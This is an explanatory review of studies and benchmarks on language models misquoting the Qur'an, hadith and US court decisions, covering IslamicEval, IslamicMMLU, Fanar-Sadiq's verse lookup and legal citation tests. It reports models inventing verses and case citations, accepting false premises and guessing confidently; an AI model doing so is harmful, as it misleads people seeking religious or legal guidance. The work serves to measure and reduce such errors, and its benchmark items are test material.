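They averaged the scores over the classes, because ordinary text takes up most of an answer and a program that marked nothing would otherwise have looked accurate. In the second part, programs judged whether each passage was correct. In the third, the programs had to supply the complete genuine text for each false passage or report that there was none. The score for both parts was accuracy, the share of correct answers.

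| Part | Best team | Score | Qur'an | Hadith | Score for one fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the quotation | BurhanAI | 90.1% | 89.5% | 87.0% | – |
| Judge it | TCE | 89.8% | 91.2% | 86.6% | 70.0% (all correct) |
| Correct it | HUMAIN | 68.2% | 62.2% | 75.7% | 67.5% (none correctable) |

The result in the last row is barely better than giving the same answer every time. About two thirds of the false quotations had no valid correction, so a program that always answered "wrong" would have scored 67.5%. The published percentages fit a test of 308 false quotations, which would mean the winning system got 210 right, and always answering "wrong" would have got 208.

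Mubarak and colleagues write that systems did consistently better on the Qur'an than on hadith, but both teams that entered the correction task did better on hadith. A likely reason is that more of the false hadith had no genuine original, so the correct answer would more often be "wrong". The organisers don't give separate figures that would confirm this.

### HUMAIN's pipeline

*HUMAIN at IslamicEval 2025 Shared Task 1* (Omayrah, Alkhereyf and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company, entered in all three parts of the task on false quotations.

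The first stage prompts GPT-4o to copy out an answer with brackets around each verse or hadith. GPT-4o sometimes changes a space or drops a word as it copies, which would shift the positions of the brackets. The program therefore aligns the copy with the original, using a method developed for comparing proteins, and transfers the brackets to the original. This stage scored 87.2% on the final test. On the development data, which teams used for tuning, precision was 87% and recall 76%, so it missed more text than it marked wrongly.

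BurhanAI did slightly better with a different approach. In *BurhanAI at IslamicEval 2025 Shared Task*, Al Adel, Soliman and colleagues (2025) asked a reasoning model, o4-mini, for the positions directly. Because language models count characters badly, the team let o4-mini write and run short programs to count them.

HUMAIN's second stage strips the vowel marks and punctuation from each quotation and looks for an exact match in the reference texts. If it finds none, it still accepts a verse that is at least 90% similar to a genuine one, but it accepts a hadith only if the quotation appears word for word inside a stored hadith. It measures the similarity of two verses by the longest series of characters that both contain in the same order.

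Omayrah and colleagues chose the looser rule for the Qur'an because its quotations come in several spellings, as the example of *insān* shows, while their hadith texts were more uniform. On the development data, the looser rule raised accuracy on verses from 88% to 91%. But it also lets through some serious errors in a text where every letter matters. The Arabic word *lā*, "not", has two letters, and a 60-character verse that has lost it is still about 95% similar to the original.

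On the final test, this stage judged 77% of hadith correctly, compared with 90% of verses. On the development data, 97% of the hadith it accepted were genuine, but it rejected about a quarter of the genuine ones.

TCE, the winning team in this part, handled hadith more flexibly. ElKoumy, Allam and colleagues (2025), in *TCE at IslamicEval 2025*, used a search program to find the most similar genuine passages, then asked GPT-4o to compare each with the quotation. They told it to require a word-for-word match for verses but to allow minor variations in hadith. TCE beat HUMAIN by one percentage point on verses and ten on hadith, which suggests that variant wording caused many of HUMAIN's errors.

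TCE's errors were mostly false quotations that it accepted as genuine. On the development data, it recognised nearly 99% of the genuine quotations, but 13% of the quotations it accepted were false. Removing the vowel marks lowered its accuracy from 90% to 87%, with most of the loss on verses. HUMAIN's system removes the marks from everything, so it can't detect an error like *khalaqa* for *khuliqa*.

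The third stage searches for the passage that the model misquoted. It first narrows the search to texts that share words or three-letter sequences with the false quotation, then tries an exact match, then applies the similarity measure. A separate language model then scores the best candidates by meaning, and the program combines this score with the similarity in wording. If the best candidate scores below 0.85 for a verse or 0.75 for a hadith, the program outputs "wrong".

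| Method | Development data | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 54.6% | 57.5% |
| Exact match added | 60.1% | 65.9% |
| Comparison of meaning added | 72.7% | 68.2% |

The first two versions did worse on the final test than answering "wrong" every time. Comparing meanings added more than 12 points on the development data but only about two on the final test, so Omayrah and colleagues may have fitted their settings too closely to the examples they had. BurhanAI also gave GPT-5 the complete reference texts and tools to search them, but GPT-5 scored 61%, which was also worse than always answering "wrong".

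The hardest cases for HUMAIN were false quotations on the same subject as a genuine verse but in quite different words. In one, a model had invented a verse about illness. The specialists corrected it to verse 26:80, "And when I am ill, it is He who cures me", although the two shared little beyond the words "when" and "ill". Omayrah and colleagues doubt that this should count as a correction. The invented verse had a different meaning, and replacing it with a genuine one could make an answer look better supported than it was.

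For this reason, a checking tool would probably be more useful if it flagged the false verse and let the reader choose the replacement. Mubarak and colleagues instead conclude that developers should prevent false quotations by giving models the genuine text before they answer.

Programs in the competition also had to give a verdict on every quotation, even when the evidence was unclear. *When the Model Shouldn't Cite* (Rushdi, Khan and Akengin) proposes letting them abstain. For each quotation, the method collects seven verdicts from different language models and withholds judgement when too many disagree. This should help with borderline wording, but not when all the models make the same mistake.

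IslamicEval's *When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?* announces the competition's second edition, which covers some of what the first left out. The new edition separates each citation into the verse, the text of the hadith, the chain of narrators and the source the model names. It also assesses whether the quotation is relevant to the question.

### Choosing a verse by its number

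IslamicMMLU tests verse numbers, which IslamicEval ignored. Of its 10,013 questions, 2,013 are about the Qur'an, and 1,066 of those give a sura and verse number and ask for the text. The four choices are the right verse, a similar verse from anywhere in the Qur'an, the verse two places before or after the right one, and "No verse at this position". The fourth choice is correct when the question gives a number higher than that of the sura's last verse.

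For verse 86:5 the nearby verse is 86:7, about a fluid that comes from between the backbone and the ribs. The similar one is 55:3, "He created man". Abdelaal and colleagues measured similarity by dividing the number of different words that two verses share by the number in both together:

$$
J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}
$$

After normalisation, verse 86:5 has four words and 55:3 has two, both of which also appear in 86:5, so the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. One of the shared words is *khuliqa* in 86:5 and *khalaqa* in 55:3, and these match only because normalisation removes the vowel marks. The test uses only verses whose similarity to some other verse is above 0.4, so a model can't rely on recognising a distinctive phrase.

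Abdelaal and colleagues tested 26 models in early 2026. The table shows eight of them, with their scores on the two other kinds of question about the Qur'an.

| Model | Text of a numbered verse | Sura a verse comes from | Number of verses in a sura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.1% | 99.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 98.9% | 96.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.0% | 96.0% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 71.1% | 62.3% |
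| DeepSeek v3.2 | 41.5% | 78.5% | 99.1% |
| Fanar | 39.9% | 75.3% | 82.5% |
| ALLaM-7B | 31.2% | 54.9% | 70.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.6% | 40.3% | 29.8% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so the weakest models could barely tell the verses apart. Fanar-Sadiq, a version of Fanar that looks up verses before answering, scored 93.2%.

Several models could identify which sura a verse came from much more reliably than they could find a verse by number. DeepSeek v3.2 could also give the number of verses in nearly every sura, yet it chose the right text for a given verse number less than half the time. The models had to answer with a single letter, so a model that didn't reason first couldn't recite the sura and count the verses.

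In IslamicEval, ALLaM-7B quoted verses correctly 84% of the time, more than any other model. Its score of 31% here suggests that a model can learn the wording of the Qur'an well without learning the chapter and verse numbers. The comparison is not exact, because in IslamicEval the model could choose verses it remembered.

Abdelaal and colleagues don't publish counts of which wrong answers the models chose, which would be the most useful detail. They report only that weaker models often confused suras of similar length or from the same period of Muhammad's life. Choosing the verse two places away would suggest that a model had identified the right sura but got the verse's position wrong, and choosing the similar verse would suggest that it had confused two wordings. On a trap question, choosing any verse would be a false quotation.

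They also don't give separate scores for the trap questions. Gemini 3 Flash made only about ten errors on the 1,066 questions, so it can't have failed many of the trap questions. But the test offers "No verse at this position" as a choice, and a model that picks it from a list may still invent a verse when someone just asks for the text.

The gap between identifying a text and judging its authenticity was wider on the 4,000 hadith questions. Gemini 3 Flash named the right collection for 96.4% of hadith but gave the right grade of authenticity for only 82.9%, the best grading result. Even that score may overstate the models' ability, because the "fabricated" examples came from Arabic poems. A real forgery imitates the style of a hadith and would probably be harder to recognise.

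### False quotations in longer answers

In ordinary use, a false quotation often appears in an otherwise correct answer. For *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) had specialists examine 1,000 answers about Islam by a Fanar model with 9 billion parameters. They counted an answer as hallucinated if any part of it was false, even if only a supporting quotation or verse number was wrong. By this rule, 497 answers failed, with 686 separate errors. These errors include wrong names and dates, so fewer than 497 answers contained a false quotation, but the paper doesn't report how many.

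*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that used these answers. Programs had to decide whether an answer contained a hallucination and then pick the correct answer from six choices. They could use models of up to 13 billion parameters but no retrieval. On the Islamic questions, the best team scored 88.2% and the organisers' baseline scored 66.2%. The score averages the F1 for detecting hallucinations and the share of questions on which a program got both steps right. When programs couldn't see the six choices while judging the answer, the best score fell to 85.9%.

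*Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (Ziani, 2026) examines the mistakes of one such program. In one case, the program accepted an answer in which Fanar had attributed a prayer from verse 7:89 to the prophet Hud, although the speaker is Shu'ayb. Comparing the quoted words with the Qur'an wouldn't have revealed the error, because the quotation was genuine.

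In another case, the program correctly rejected Fanar's answer about which of Muhammad's companions died last, but then chose the same wrong name from the six options. As in IslamicEval, detecting an error was easier than correcting it.

A third apparent mistake may not have been one. When asked which verse makes fasting a duty, Fanar cited 2:185, which tells those present in the month of Ramadan to fast. The answer key had 2:183, which prescribes fasting for believers. The program accepted Fanar's answer and was marked wrong, but Ziani considers both verses defensible.

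## Fanar-Sadiq and other Islamic question-answering systems that look verses up

IslamicEval's organisers concluded that developers should give a model the genuine text before it answers. Fanar-Sadiq, an Arabic and English assistant for questions about Islam, goes further for some requests, using an ordinary program to fetch the verse and put it in the answer. The Qatar Computing Research Institute built the assistant as part of its Fanar family of models, and the websites IslamWeb and IslamOnline use it. In *Fanar-Sadiq*, Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues (2026) report about 1.9 million uses in less than a year.

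### From question to verse

When someone asks, "What does verse 2:255 say?" (the Throne Verse), a small classifier first checks whether the question is about Islam. A language model then assigns it to one of nine categories, such as religious rulings, requests for Qur'anic text, inheritance calculations and prayer times, and gives a confidence score from 0 to 1. If the score is below 0.5, a second method compares the question with stored examples of each category and picks the closest category.

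This routing chose the right category for 90.1% of 700 real questions. GPT-5, without special preparation, was right on 89.3%, or about six fewer questions. Only 4.7% of the questions, or about 33, asked for Qur'anic text, so the overall accuracy is weak evidence of how often such requests reach the verse database.

The model next classifies the question as a request for a particular verse, a whole sura, a statistic or an interpretation. If it is for a particular verse, ordinary code handles the remaining steps. The program reads the reference as sura 2, verse 255. It can also parse "Al-Baqarah 255" or "last 3 verses of Al-Baqarah", and it can usually match a misspelt sura name. It then checks that the verse exists. Verse 2:255 passes, but a request for 2:287 produces an error message because the sura has no such verse. The program can therefore answer this kind of trap question correctly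 even if the model would give the wrong length for the sura.

Finally, the program fetches the verse and builds a link to Quran.com from the same two numbers. The database stores the Arabic in both the traditional spelling, with all its marks, and a simplified form. The program can search the simplified text and display the full one, which avoids the spelling problem with words like *insān*.

Some requests need a search or a count, such as how many verses are in the last of the Qur'an's thirty parts (564). For these, a small model trained on 48,000 examples translates the question into a database query. In a test drawn from real use, it got all 62 retrieval questions right, and 70 of 74 counting questions when given five worked examples first. With the same help, a general Fanar model got 59 of the retrieval questions and 62 of the counting questions right. GPT-5 wrote the queries that served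 as the answer key, so some of the expected answers may be wrong.

### Verses inside longer answers

Most people ask for something other than a verse. In the routing test, 31% of questions were requests for a ruling and 29% were about Islam in general. A language model writes the answers to these questions, so it can still misquote.

For a question such as whether Islam permits music, Fanar-Sadiq retrieves up to 12 documents by default from a library of scripture, legal works and fatwas (scholars' answers to religious questions). The model is instructed to separate the ruling from the evidence, put a numbered tag after each claim, and express uncertainty when sources conflict. It can call a function to get the exact text of a verse. After the model finishes, a program matches each tag to a retrieved document, removes duplicates and prints the references in a single format. Readers can then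 easily trace a claim to a document, but the program doesn't check that the document supports the claim.

*Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate check on quotations. The developers had excluded verses from the training data, but user logs showed that the model still quoted them spontaneously. They then trained it to put markers around any verse it writes. In Fanar-Sadiq, a later program finds Qur'anic text using patterns and approximate matching, compares it with the stored text, and replaces it with the genuine verse.

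This should work well for small slips, such as *khalaqa* for *khuliqa* in verse 86:5, but it is riskier when the wording is further from any real verse. Neither paper gives an accuracy figure for the replacement step, and IslamicEval's results for correcting false quotations were poor. Fanar-Sadiq may face easier cases, because IslamicEval's quotations came from small models that often invented verses. But the program could still insert the wrong verse.

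Repetition in the Qur'an makes this more likely. *Muslim* (2026), which describes a voice assistant, reports that, after normalisation, 16.5% of verses share their first four words with at least one other verse. When someone recites such an opening, the assistant asks for more words instead of guessing. Even a complete verse may match more than one reference, since the refrain "Then which of your Lord's favours will you deny?" appears 31 times in sura 55.

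The assistant matches verses without a language model, using the method in *A Corpus-Aligned Uthmani-to-Standard Quranic Word Mapping and a Deterministic Recitation Validator* (2026). The program first looks for verses that contain all the recited words, then allows other words from the same Arabic root, then accepts a verse that contains at least 60% of the words, and finally looks for roughly similar spelling. It got 122 of 124 test cases right. In both failures, one wrong word had made the recitation an exact match for a different verse, and stricter matching would not reliably prevent that.

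### Three ways to produce a quotation

A model can write a verse from memory or copy it from text that a program has retrieved. It can also give only the verse's reference, and a program can insert the words.

| Error | Written from memory | Copied from retrieved text | Inserted by address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented address | possible | less likely | the lookup fails |
| Misquotation | possible | less likely | only if the stored text is wrong |
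| Mismatched address | possible | less likely | no, because the label and the words come from one record |
| Misrepresentation | possible | possible | possible |

A model can misquote a verse even when copying it from retrieved text, because it still generates each word itself. In IslamicEval, the verses that Gemma quoted still contained many errors even with retrieval.

When a program inserts a verse by its reference, the model no longer has to copy the text, but the result depends heavily on the model choosing the right reference. One essay examined in *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* quoted "There is no compulsion in religion" as verse 2:62, when it is 2:256. If the model had supplied only the number, a program would have printed the real 2:62, which promises a reward to believers, Jews, Christians and Sabians who do good. That verse would not have made the essay's point. An attentive reader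 might notice the problem, but a program that checks only whether the words match the reference would find no error.

A verse quoted in full can also mislead if its meaning depends on the verses around it. Verse 107:4 reads "So woe to those who pray", and 107:5 completes the sentence with "who are heedless of their prayer". A program could quote 107:4 alone, word for word, and seem to show that the Qur'an condemns prayer. Showing the surrounding verses would help, but it would help less with an error like the one Ziani found, where the prayer quoted from 7:89 was genuine but the model's own sentence about it named the wrong prophet.

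A neat reference may also make people less careful. *Visual Sanad* (2026) tests whether models that can read images have a similar weakness. It shows them pictures of English Qur'an quotations, some with the wrong verse number, and asks whether each quotation matches its reference. Some pictures have decoration that suggests religious authority, and one version of the instructions warns models not to treat borders or "verification headers" as evidence.

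Fanar-Sadiq's clearest use of insertion by address is for supplications, the prayers Muslims say on particular occasions. If someone asks what to say before sleeping, a program finds up to five occasions with a similar meaning and gives the model a numbered list of them. The model replies only with numbers, such as "1,3", or with "none". A program then inserts the stored Arabic, translation and reference, so the model can't misquote a prayer, though it can still choose the wrong one.

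General-purpose interfaces offer something similar for any document. Anthropic added a Citations feature to its developer interface in January 2025. According to its documentation, the developer supplies the documents, and the model's answer includes pointers to the passages that support its claims. A pointer gives character positions in plain text, page numbers in a PDF, or block numbers if the developer has already divided the text. The interface extracts the cited words from the document, and Anthropic guarantees that the pointers are valid. A developer who made each verse a separate block could convert the block numbers into chapter and verse references. OpenAI's file search tool identifies the cited file but not the passage within it.

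A model can give a valid pointer and still misrepresent the passage. It may also quote from memory elsewhere in its answer, so an application has to display the extracted words and treat any other quotation as unchecked.

### Fanar-Sadiq's results

Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues compared the whole system with several models on five tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the systems. Fanar-2-27B is the general Fanar model with 27 billion parameters.

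| Test | Fanar-2-27B | Fanar-Sadiq | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PalmX (general Islamic knowledge) | 72.5 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 84.4 |
| QIAS (inheritance) | 63.5 | 72.2 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| IslamTrust (values) | 83.2 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| IslamicFaithQA (short open questions) | 48.2 | 65.4 | 51.2 | 56.6 |
| FatwaQA (rulings, open questions) | 44.5 | 65.1 | 63.6 | 67.0 |
| Average | 62.4 | 76.5 | 77.1 | 79.6 |

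The 14-point gain over Fanar-2-27B is good evidence that the tools help. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is less informative, because those models had no retrieval, tools or web search. With access to the same database, either might do better than Fanar-Sadiq.

The weak result on inheritance resembles the problem of choosing a verse, because a model can make the wrong choice even after a program has produced the right result. Fanar-Sadiq works out each heir's share with fixed rules. In a separate test, GPT-5 judged that its results matched published fatwas in 802 of 883 cases, or about 91%. On QIAS, however, the system also has to match its calculation to one of several lettered answers, and Abbas and colleagues think that it loses points at that step.

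None of the five tests measures whether quotations are exact. IslamicMMLU comes closer to measuring this. Since Fanar-Sadiq has the whole text of the Qur'an, many of its errors on that test probably came from routing or from choosing among the answers. Users rated 6,441 of its answers and liked 77.4% of them, but someone who doesn't know a verse by heart may well like an answer that misquotes it.

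### Searching once and searching repeatedly

Fanar-Sadiq's largest lead is on IslamicFaithQA, a test which Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues (2026) introduced in *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, another name for answering with retrieval. GPT-4.1 made the test by rewriting questions from existing collections as 3,810 short factual questions, in Arabic and English, each with a single accepted answer.

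GPT-4.1 also grades the answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Regardless of hedging, a guess counts as correct if it contains the right answer and nothing that contradicts it, and as incorrect if it is wrong. "I don't know" and incomplete answers with no false statements count as not attempted. Human graders agreed with GPT-4.1 on 79% of a sample of 200 answers, so small differences between models' scores may not mean much.

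The main score is the percentage of correct answers, which counts a wrong answer the same as an abstention. It therefore rewards guessing, an incentive that Kalai and colleagues criticised. For models without retrieval, Bhatia and colleagues also publish the percentages of wrong answers and abstentions, so readers can calculate the effect of penalising wrong answers. The last column subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so a model raises its expected score by guessing only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

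| Model, on Arabic questions | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar-2-27B | 48.2% | 21.5% | 30.3% | 26.7 |
| ALLaM-7B | 42.7% | 52.9% | 4.4% | −10.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 16.0% | 12.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 74.0% | 13.0% | −61.0 |

ALLaM-7B has the second-highest percentage correct of the models tested, but with this penalty it would score lower than a program that always said "I don't know". Qwen3-14B would overtake it by abstaining from most questions. The penalised score is probably the better measure for someone seeking religious guidance.

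The experiment compared two ways of searching the Qur'an. In the simpler one, a program finds the five verses closest in meaning to the question and gives them to the model. In the other, which Bhatia and colleagues call agentic, the model controls the search. It can search the whole text or one sura, read a verse by number, or look up facts about a sura, and it can search again after getting the results.

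| Model | No retrieval | One search | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.9% | 38.9% | 48.9% |
| Fanar-2-27B | 48.7% | 51.5% | 57.3% |

Part of Qwen3-4B's first gain came from extra training, which had raised its score to 30.8% before it could search. Going from one search to several added ten points for Qwen and almost six for Fanar without further training, probably because the first search often misses relevant verses. On an IslamicEval task, the search tool's mean average precision, which rewards placing relevant verses near the top of the results, was only 0.138 out of 1.

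With the extra searching, Qwen3-4B took 3.45 seconds per question instead of 0.52, called its tools six times on average and used about three times as much text.

Bhatia and colleagues list 36 questions that the model got right only with repeated searches. With one search, it abstained on 24 and answered 12 wrongly. The 36 must be a sample, since a ten-point gain on 3,810 questions means about 380 more correct answers. Bhatia and colleagues don't say how many correct answers became wrong, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from fewer errors and how much from fewer abstentions.

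In one of the paper's examples, the question was when the time for the dawn prayer begins. After one search, Qwen3-4B confused dawn with sunrise. After several, it correctly answered "true dawn" and cited verse 2:187. That verse supports the answer only indirectly, because it says when the daily fast begins, which is also at dawn. GPT-4.1 marked the answer correct by comparing it with the key. It was not instructed to check the verse, so a model could score well on this test while citing verses that have little to do with its answers.

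Searching only the Qur'an also limits what a model can find. Inheritance law makes up 26% of the questions, and many others depend on hadith or legal scholarship. This may explain why Fanar-Sadiq, which has a larger library and an inheritance calculator, scored 65.4%, while Fanar-2-27B with repeated search scored 57.3%. Fanar-Sadiq's library also includes fatwas, and some of the test questions come from a collection of fatwas about the pilgrimage to Mecca, so it may have found a few of the answers directly.

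### GPT-4o, Ansari AI and Fanar

*Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (October 2025) compared GPT-4o with two assistants made for Muslim users, Ansari AI and Fanar. Ansari AI adds Qur'an and hadith search to general models such as GPT-4o and Claude. The Fanar version tested was an earlier model with 9 billion parameters. Each system wrote essays on 50 titles taken from blogs by Islamic scholars. OpenAI's o3 model, with tools for looking up verses and searching the web, scored the essays from 1 to 5.

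| Criterion | GPT-4o | Ansari AI | Fanar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic accuracy | 3.93 | 3.68 | 2.76 |
| Citations | 3.38 | 3.32 | 1.82 |
| Average of all six criteria | 3.90 | 3.79 | 3.04 |

Ansari's search tools brought no visible advantage in citations. The 0.06-point gap between Ansari and GPT-4o could easily be chance with 50 essays each. The prompt called for a thorough essay for a general audience and didn't mention sources, which may have made Ansari less likely to search.

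A second AI grader compared the three essays on each title side by side and rated Ansari the most accurate on 42 of the 50 titles. The first grader, o3, had given GPT-4o a higher average accuracy score than Ansari. Both graders ranked Fanar last. That result is weak evidence about the current system, Fanar-Sadiq, which has a different design and uses a model three times as large. The test was also in English, while Fanar's developers concentrate on Arabic.

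Only one person reviewed the graders' work, and that person made no changes. OpenAI makes both o3 and GPT-4o, which might have favoured GPT-4o, although the essays were anonymous. The study proposes panels of three to five scholars for future tests.

One essay cited "To you your religion, to me mine" as verse 29:46, when it is 109:6. A program with a copy of the translation could have found every mistake of this kind in all 150 essays, without a scholar or an AI grader. A count of these mistakes would have been easier to interpret than a citation score of 3.38.

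## United States case law: giving citations from memory

American courts have issued far more decisions than there are verses of scripture, and the numbers in a case's citation are arbitrary. A reader could not work out from the dispute in Mata v. Avianca that the opinion begins on page 443 of volume 678, so a model without a database must have memorised the citation to give it correctly. By Kalai and colleagues' reasoning, models should often get such facts wrong when they appear only once or twice in the training text.

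Published error rates for case citations range from about 1% to more than 90%. Improvements in models explain some of that range, but much of it depends on whether the researchers or the model chose the case.

### Questions about a named case

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test. They drew 5,000 cases at random from each of the Supreme Court, the federal courts of appeals and the federal district courts, where trials take place. They then asked four models from 2023 more than 800,000 questions about these cases. The 14 kinds of question ranged from whether a case exists to what the court held.

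For nine kinds of question, they could check the answers against legal databases. No database records the holding of every case in a form a program can compare, so for the five hardest kinds they asked each question twice at a temperature of 1, where chance affects the answer, and had GPT-4 look for contradictions. At least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, but a model can repeat the same mistake, so this method gives only a minimum error rate.

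The table shows the share of wrong answers about Supreme Court cases. Every prompt included three worked examples except the one asking for the holding.

| Question | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this case exist? | 18% | 3% | 3% | 100% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 64% | 83% | 95% |
| Who wrote the majority opinion? | 80% | 83% | 86% | 88% |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
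| Give a quotation from it | 85% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Name a case that it cites | 83% | 92% | 95% | 99% |
| What did the court hold? | at least 60% | at least 73% | at least 78% | at least 92% |

Across all the questions with checkable answers and all three levels of court, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 was wrong 88% of the time. Three of the four models did no better than random guessing when asked whether the court affirmed or reversed.

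The low error rates in the first row are misleading because every case in that test was real, so a model that always answered "yes" would have made no mistakes. Dahl and colleagues therefore also asked about cases they had made up, such as SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong, 656 F.3d 262. GPT-3.5 accepted 80% of the fake appeals cases, PaLM 2 accepted 67%, GPT-4 accepted 3% and Llama 2 accepted none. Dahl and colleagues attribute the low rates for GPT-4 and Llama 2 to a habit of denying that any case exists. This explanation fits Llama 2, which denied every real case when it had the worked examples, better than it fits GPT-4. With the same prompt as for the fake cases, GPT-4 was wrong about only 24% of the real appeals cases, so it seems to have had some ability to tell real cases from fake ones. The scoring may overstate that ability, though, because an abstention counted as correct in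 both tests.

The same rule probably explains why adding worked examples to the prompt raised the error rate for quotations. Without examples, GPT-3.5 made no errors when asked to quote appeals court opinions, almost certainly because it declined. With three examples, it was wrong every time, and GPT-4's error rate rose from 0.1% to 64%. The examples would have indicated that the user expected a quotation, and the models supplied one whether or not they had memorized any.

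Errors were generally least common for the Supreme Court and most common for the district courts. All Supreme Court decisions in the test came from the *U.S. Reports*, which prints no other court's opinions, so the citation alone identified the court and the models almost never failed to name it. The *Federal Supplement* covers 94 district courts, and GPT-4 named the wrong one 83% of the time.

Dahl and colleagues also measured the prominence of Supreme Court cases using PageRank, which scores a decision higher when many other cases cite it, especially if those cases are widely cited themselves. Errors fell sharply above the 90th percentile for every model except Llama 2. The models did best on decisions from 1953 to 1969 and worst on the oldest and newest. When they couldn't identify who had written an opinion, they tended to give one of a few names. Llama 2 named Joseph Story far too often,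 and PaLM 2 favoured John McLean, another nineteenth-century justice.

### False premises and confidence

People who research a point of law may unknowingly ask a question that rests on a mistake. Dahl and colleagues tested how models respond to such questions by asking about dissents by judges who had not dissented, and asking in which year the Supreme Court overruled decisions it had never overruled. For Supreme Court cases, GPT-4 accepted the false premise in 69% of the questions about dissents and 53% of those about overrulings. PaLM 2 accepted nearly all of both. Llama 2 accepted almost none, but often because it wrongly stated that the case or the judge did not exist.

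The study also measured calibration, without asking the models how confident they were. For each question, Dahl and colleagues took the model's answer at temperature 0, $a_0$, then drew ten more answers at temperature 1 and used the share that matched as the confidence:

$$
\hat p=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\mathbf{1}[a_k=a_0]
$$

The expected calibration error was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. All four models were overconfident. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the four but was worse calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5.

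A low calibration error doesn't make a model useful. Without worked examples, PaLM 2 got practically every appeals court citation wrong, yet its calibration error on that question was only 0.004. It must have given a different citation nearly every time, so its confidence was close to zero, which matched its accuracy. A user who asked ten times would have seen the citation keep changing, but any one answer would have looked normal.

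Adjusting the confidence scores afterwards cut GPT-4's calibration error to 0.033 and Llama 2's to 0.035. For Llama 2, the adjustment put every score below 0.3, in effect marking all of its answers as untrustworthy.

Consistent answers can also be wrong. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) looked up 300 of this study's holdings in Westlaw, a commercial legal database. The contradiction test had passed 115 of them, but only 42 of the 300 were correct, so at least 73 of the consistent answers were false.

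### Listing the cases that a judge cited

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, again without giving them sources to consult. Its 23,646 test items came from 1,000 recent opinions in the Caselaw Access Project, Harvard's digital collection of American court decisions.

| Task | What the model has to do | Lowest score | Highest score |
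|---|---|---|---|
| Citation retrieval | list the cases that a judge cited, from a description of a similar dispute | 0.1 | 6.8 |
| Citation completion | list the rest, given two to four of them | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| Error detection | say whether a citation is right and correct it if not | 41 | 76 |
| Case matching | name the case behind an anonymous description | 35 | 74 |
| Case verification | say whether a cited case is the right one and name the right one if not | 67 | 96 |

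In one retrieval item, a lawyer asks which precedents to cite for a New Jersey client who was a passenger in a car that police searched without a warrant after a traffic stop. The reference answer includes 203 N.J. 328, 227 N.J. 77 and 392 U.S. 1 (Terry v. Ohio, the leading case on stop-and-frisk searches). The citations come from one opinion, which isn't named in the question.

The score is the F1 for the citations listed, from 0 to 100. Suppose the judge cited 20 cases and a model lists five real and relevant ones, one of which the judge cited. Its precision is 1/5 and its recall is 1/20, so it scores 8. That is higher than any model's average in the study, and a good lawyer working from memory might not do much better. A score below 7 therefore doesn't mean that a model invented 93% of its citations.

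The study's other main figure, the Misleading Answer Rate, covers retrieval, completion and case matching:

$$
\mathrm{MAR}=\frac{\text{answers scoring 40 or less that name a case or citation}}{\text{answers scoring 40 or less}}
$$

The rate was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models, and 89% for GPT-5 mini. It counts only low-scoring answers, so it measures how models fail rather than how often. The imaginary answer with five real and relevant cases would count as misleading, because it scores 8 and names a case. Chen and colleagues had reviewers sort a sample of the unmatched citations into invented, garbled, irrelevant and relevant ones, but give no counts. The result is good evidence that the models hardly ever abstained, but their instructions told them to list citations directly.

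In a further test, Chen and colleagues told three smaller models not to guess if they were unsure of a citation. The abstention rate rose from 0% to 37% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 10% to 30% for Qwen3-14B, but only to 2% for Mistral 7B. Correct answers stayed near zero, but the instruction made two of the models less likely to mislead someone.

That test also shows how much these scores depend on the grader. A different model graded Qwen3-14B's answers to the original questions and gave them an average of about 0.1 out of 100. In the main study, GPT-4o mini had given the same model 2.5 for retrieval and 6.3 for completion.

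Chen and colleagues conclude from the other three tasks that models are much better at verifying a citation than at producing one. This is plausible, but the scores exaggerate the difference. In case matching, the grader gives two points out of five for naming the wrong case, or 40 out of 100. Fifteen of the 21 models averaged between 39 and 44, so they may have named the wrong case nearly every time. GPT-5 mini, at 74, clearly recognised many cases, but it scored under 2 on listing what judges had cited.

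A model can answer some of the verification items from their wording alone. One begins with a discussion of the Estate of Womack, a Utah probate decision, followed by the question of whether the lawyer can cite Clayton v. University of Kansas Hospital Authority for the same principle. A model can reject the Kansas case because the names differ, without knowing anything about either decision. This may be why the small Mistral 7B had the best score on this task.

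### Writing a brief

Liu and colleagues let models choose which cases to cite, in a paper that also introduces LePhantomCite, a test of AI systems that check citations. They collected court filings that contained invented citations and worked backwards to prompts that could have produced them. One prompt describes a plaintiff's finances and asks for an objection, supported by relevant cases, to a magistrate judge's recommendation that she be required to pay court fees.

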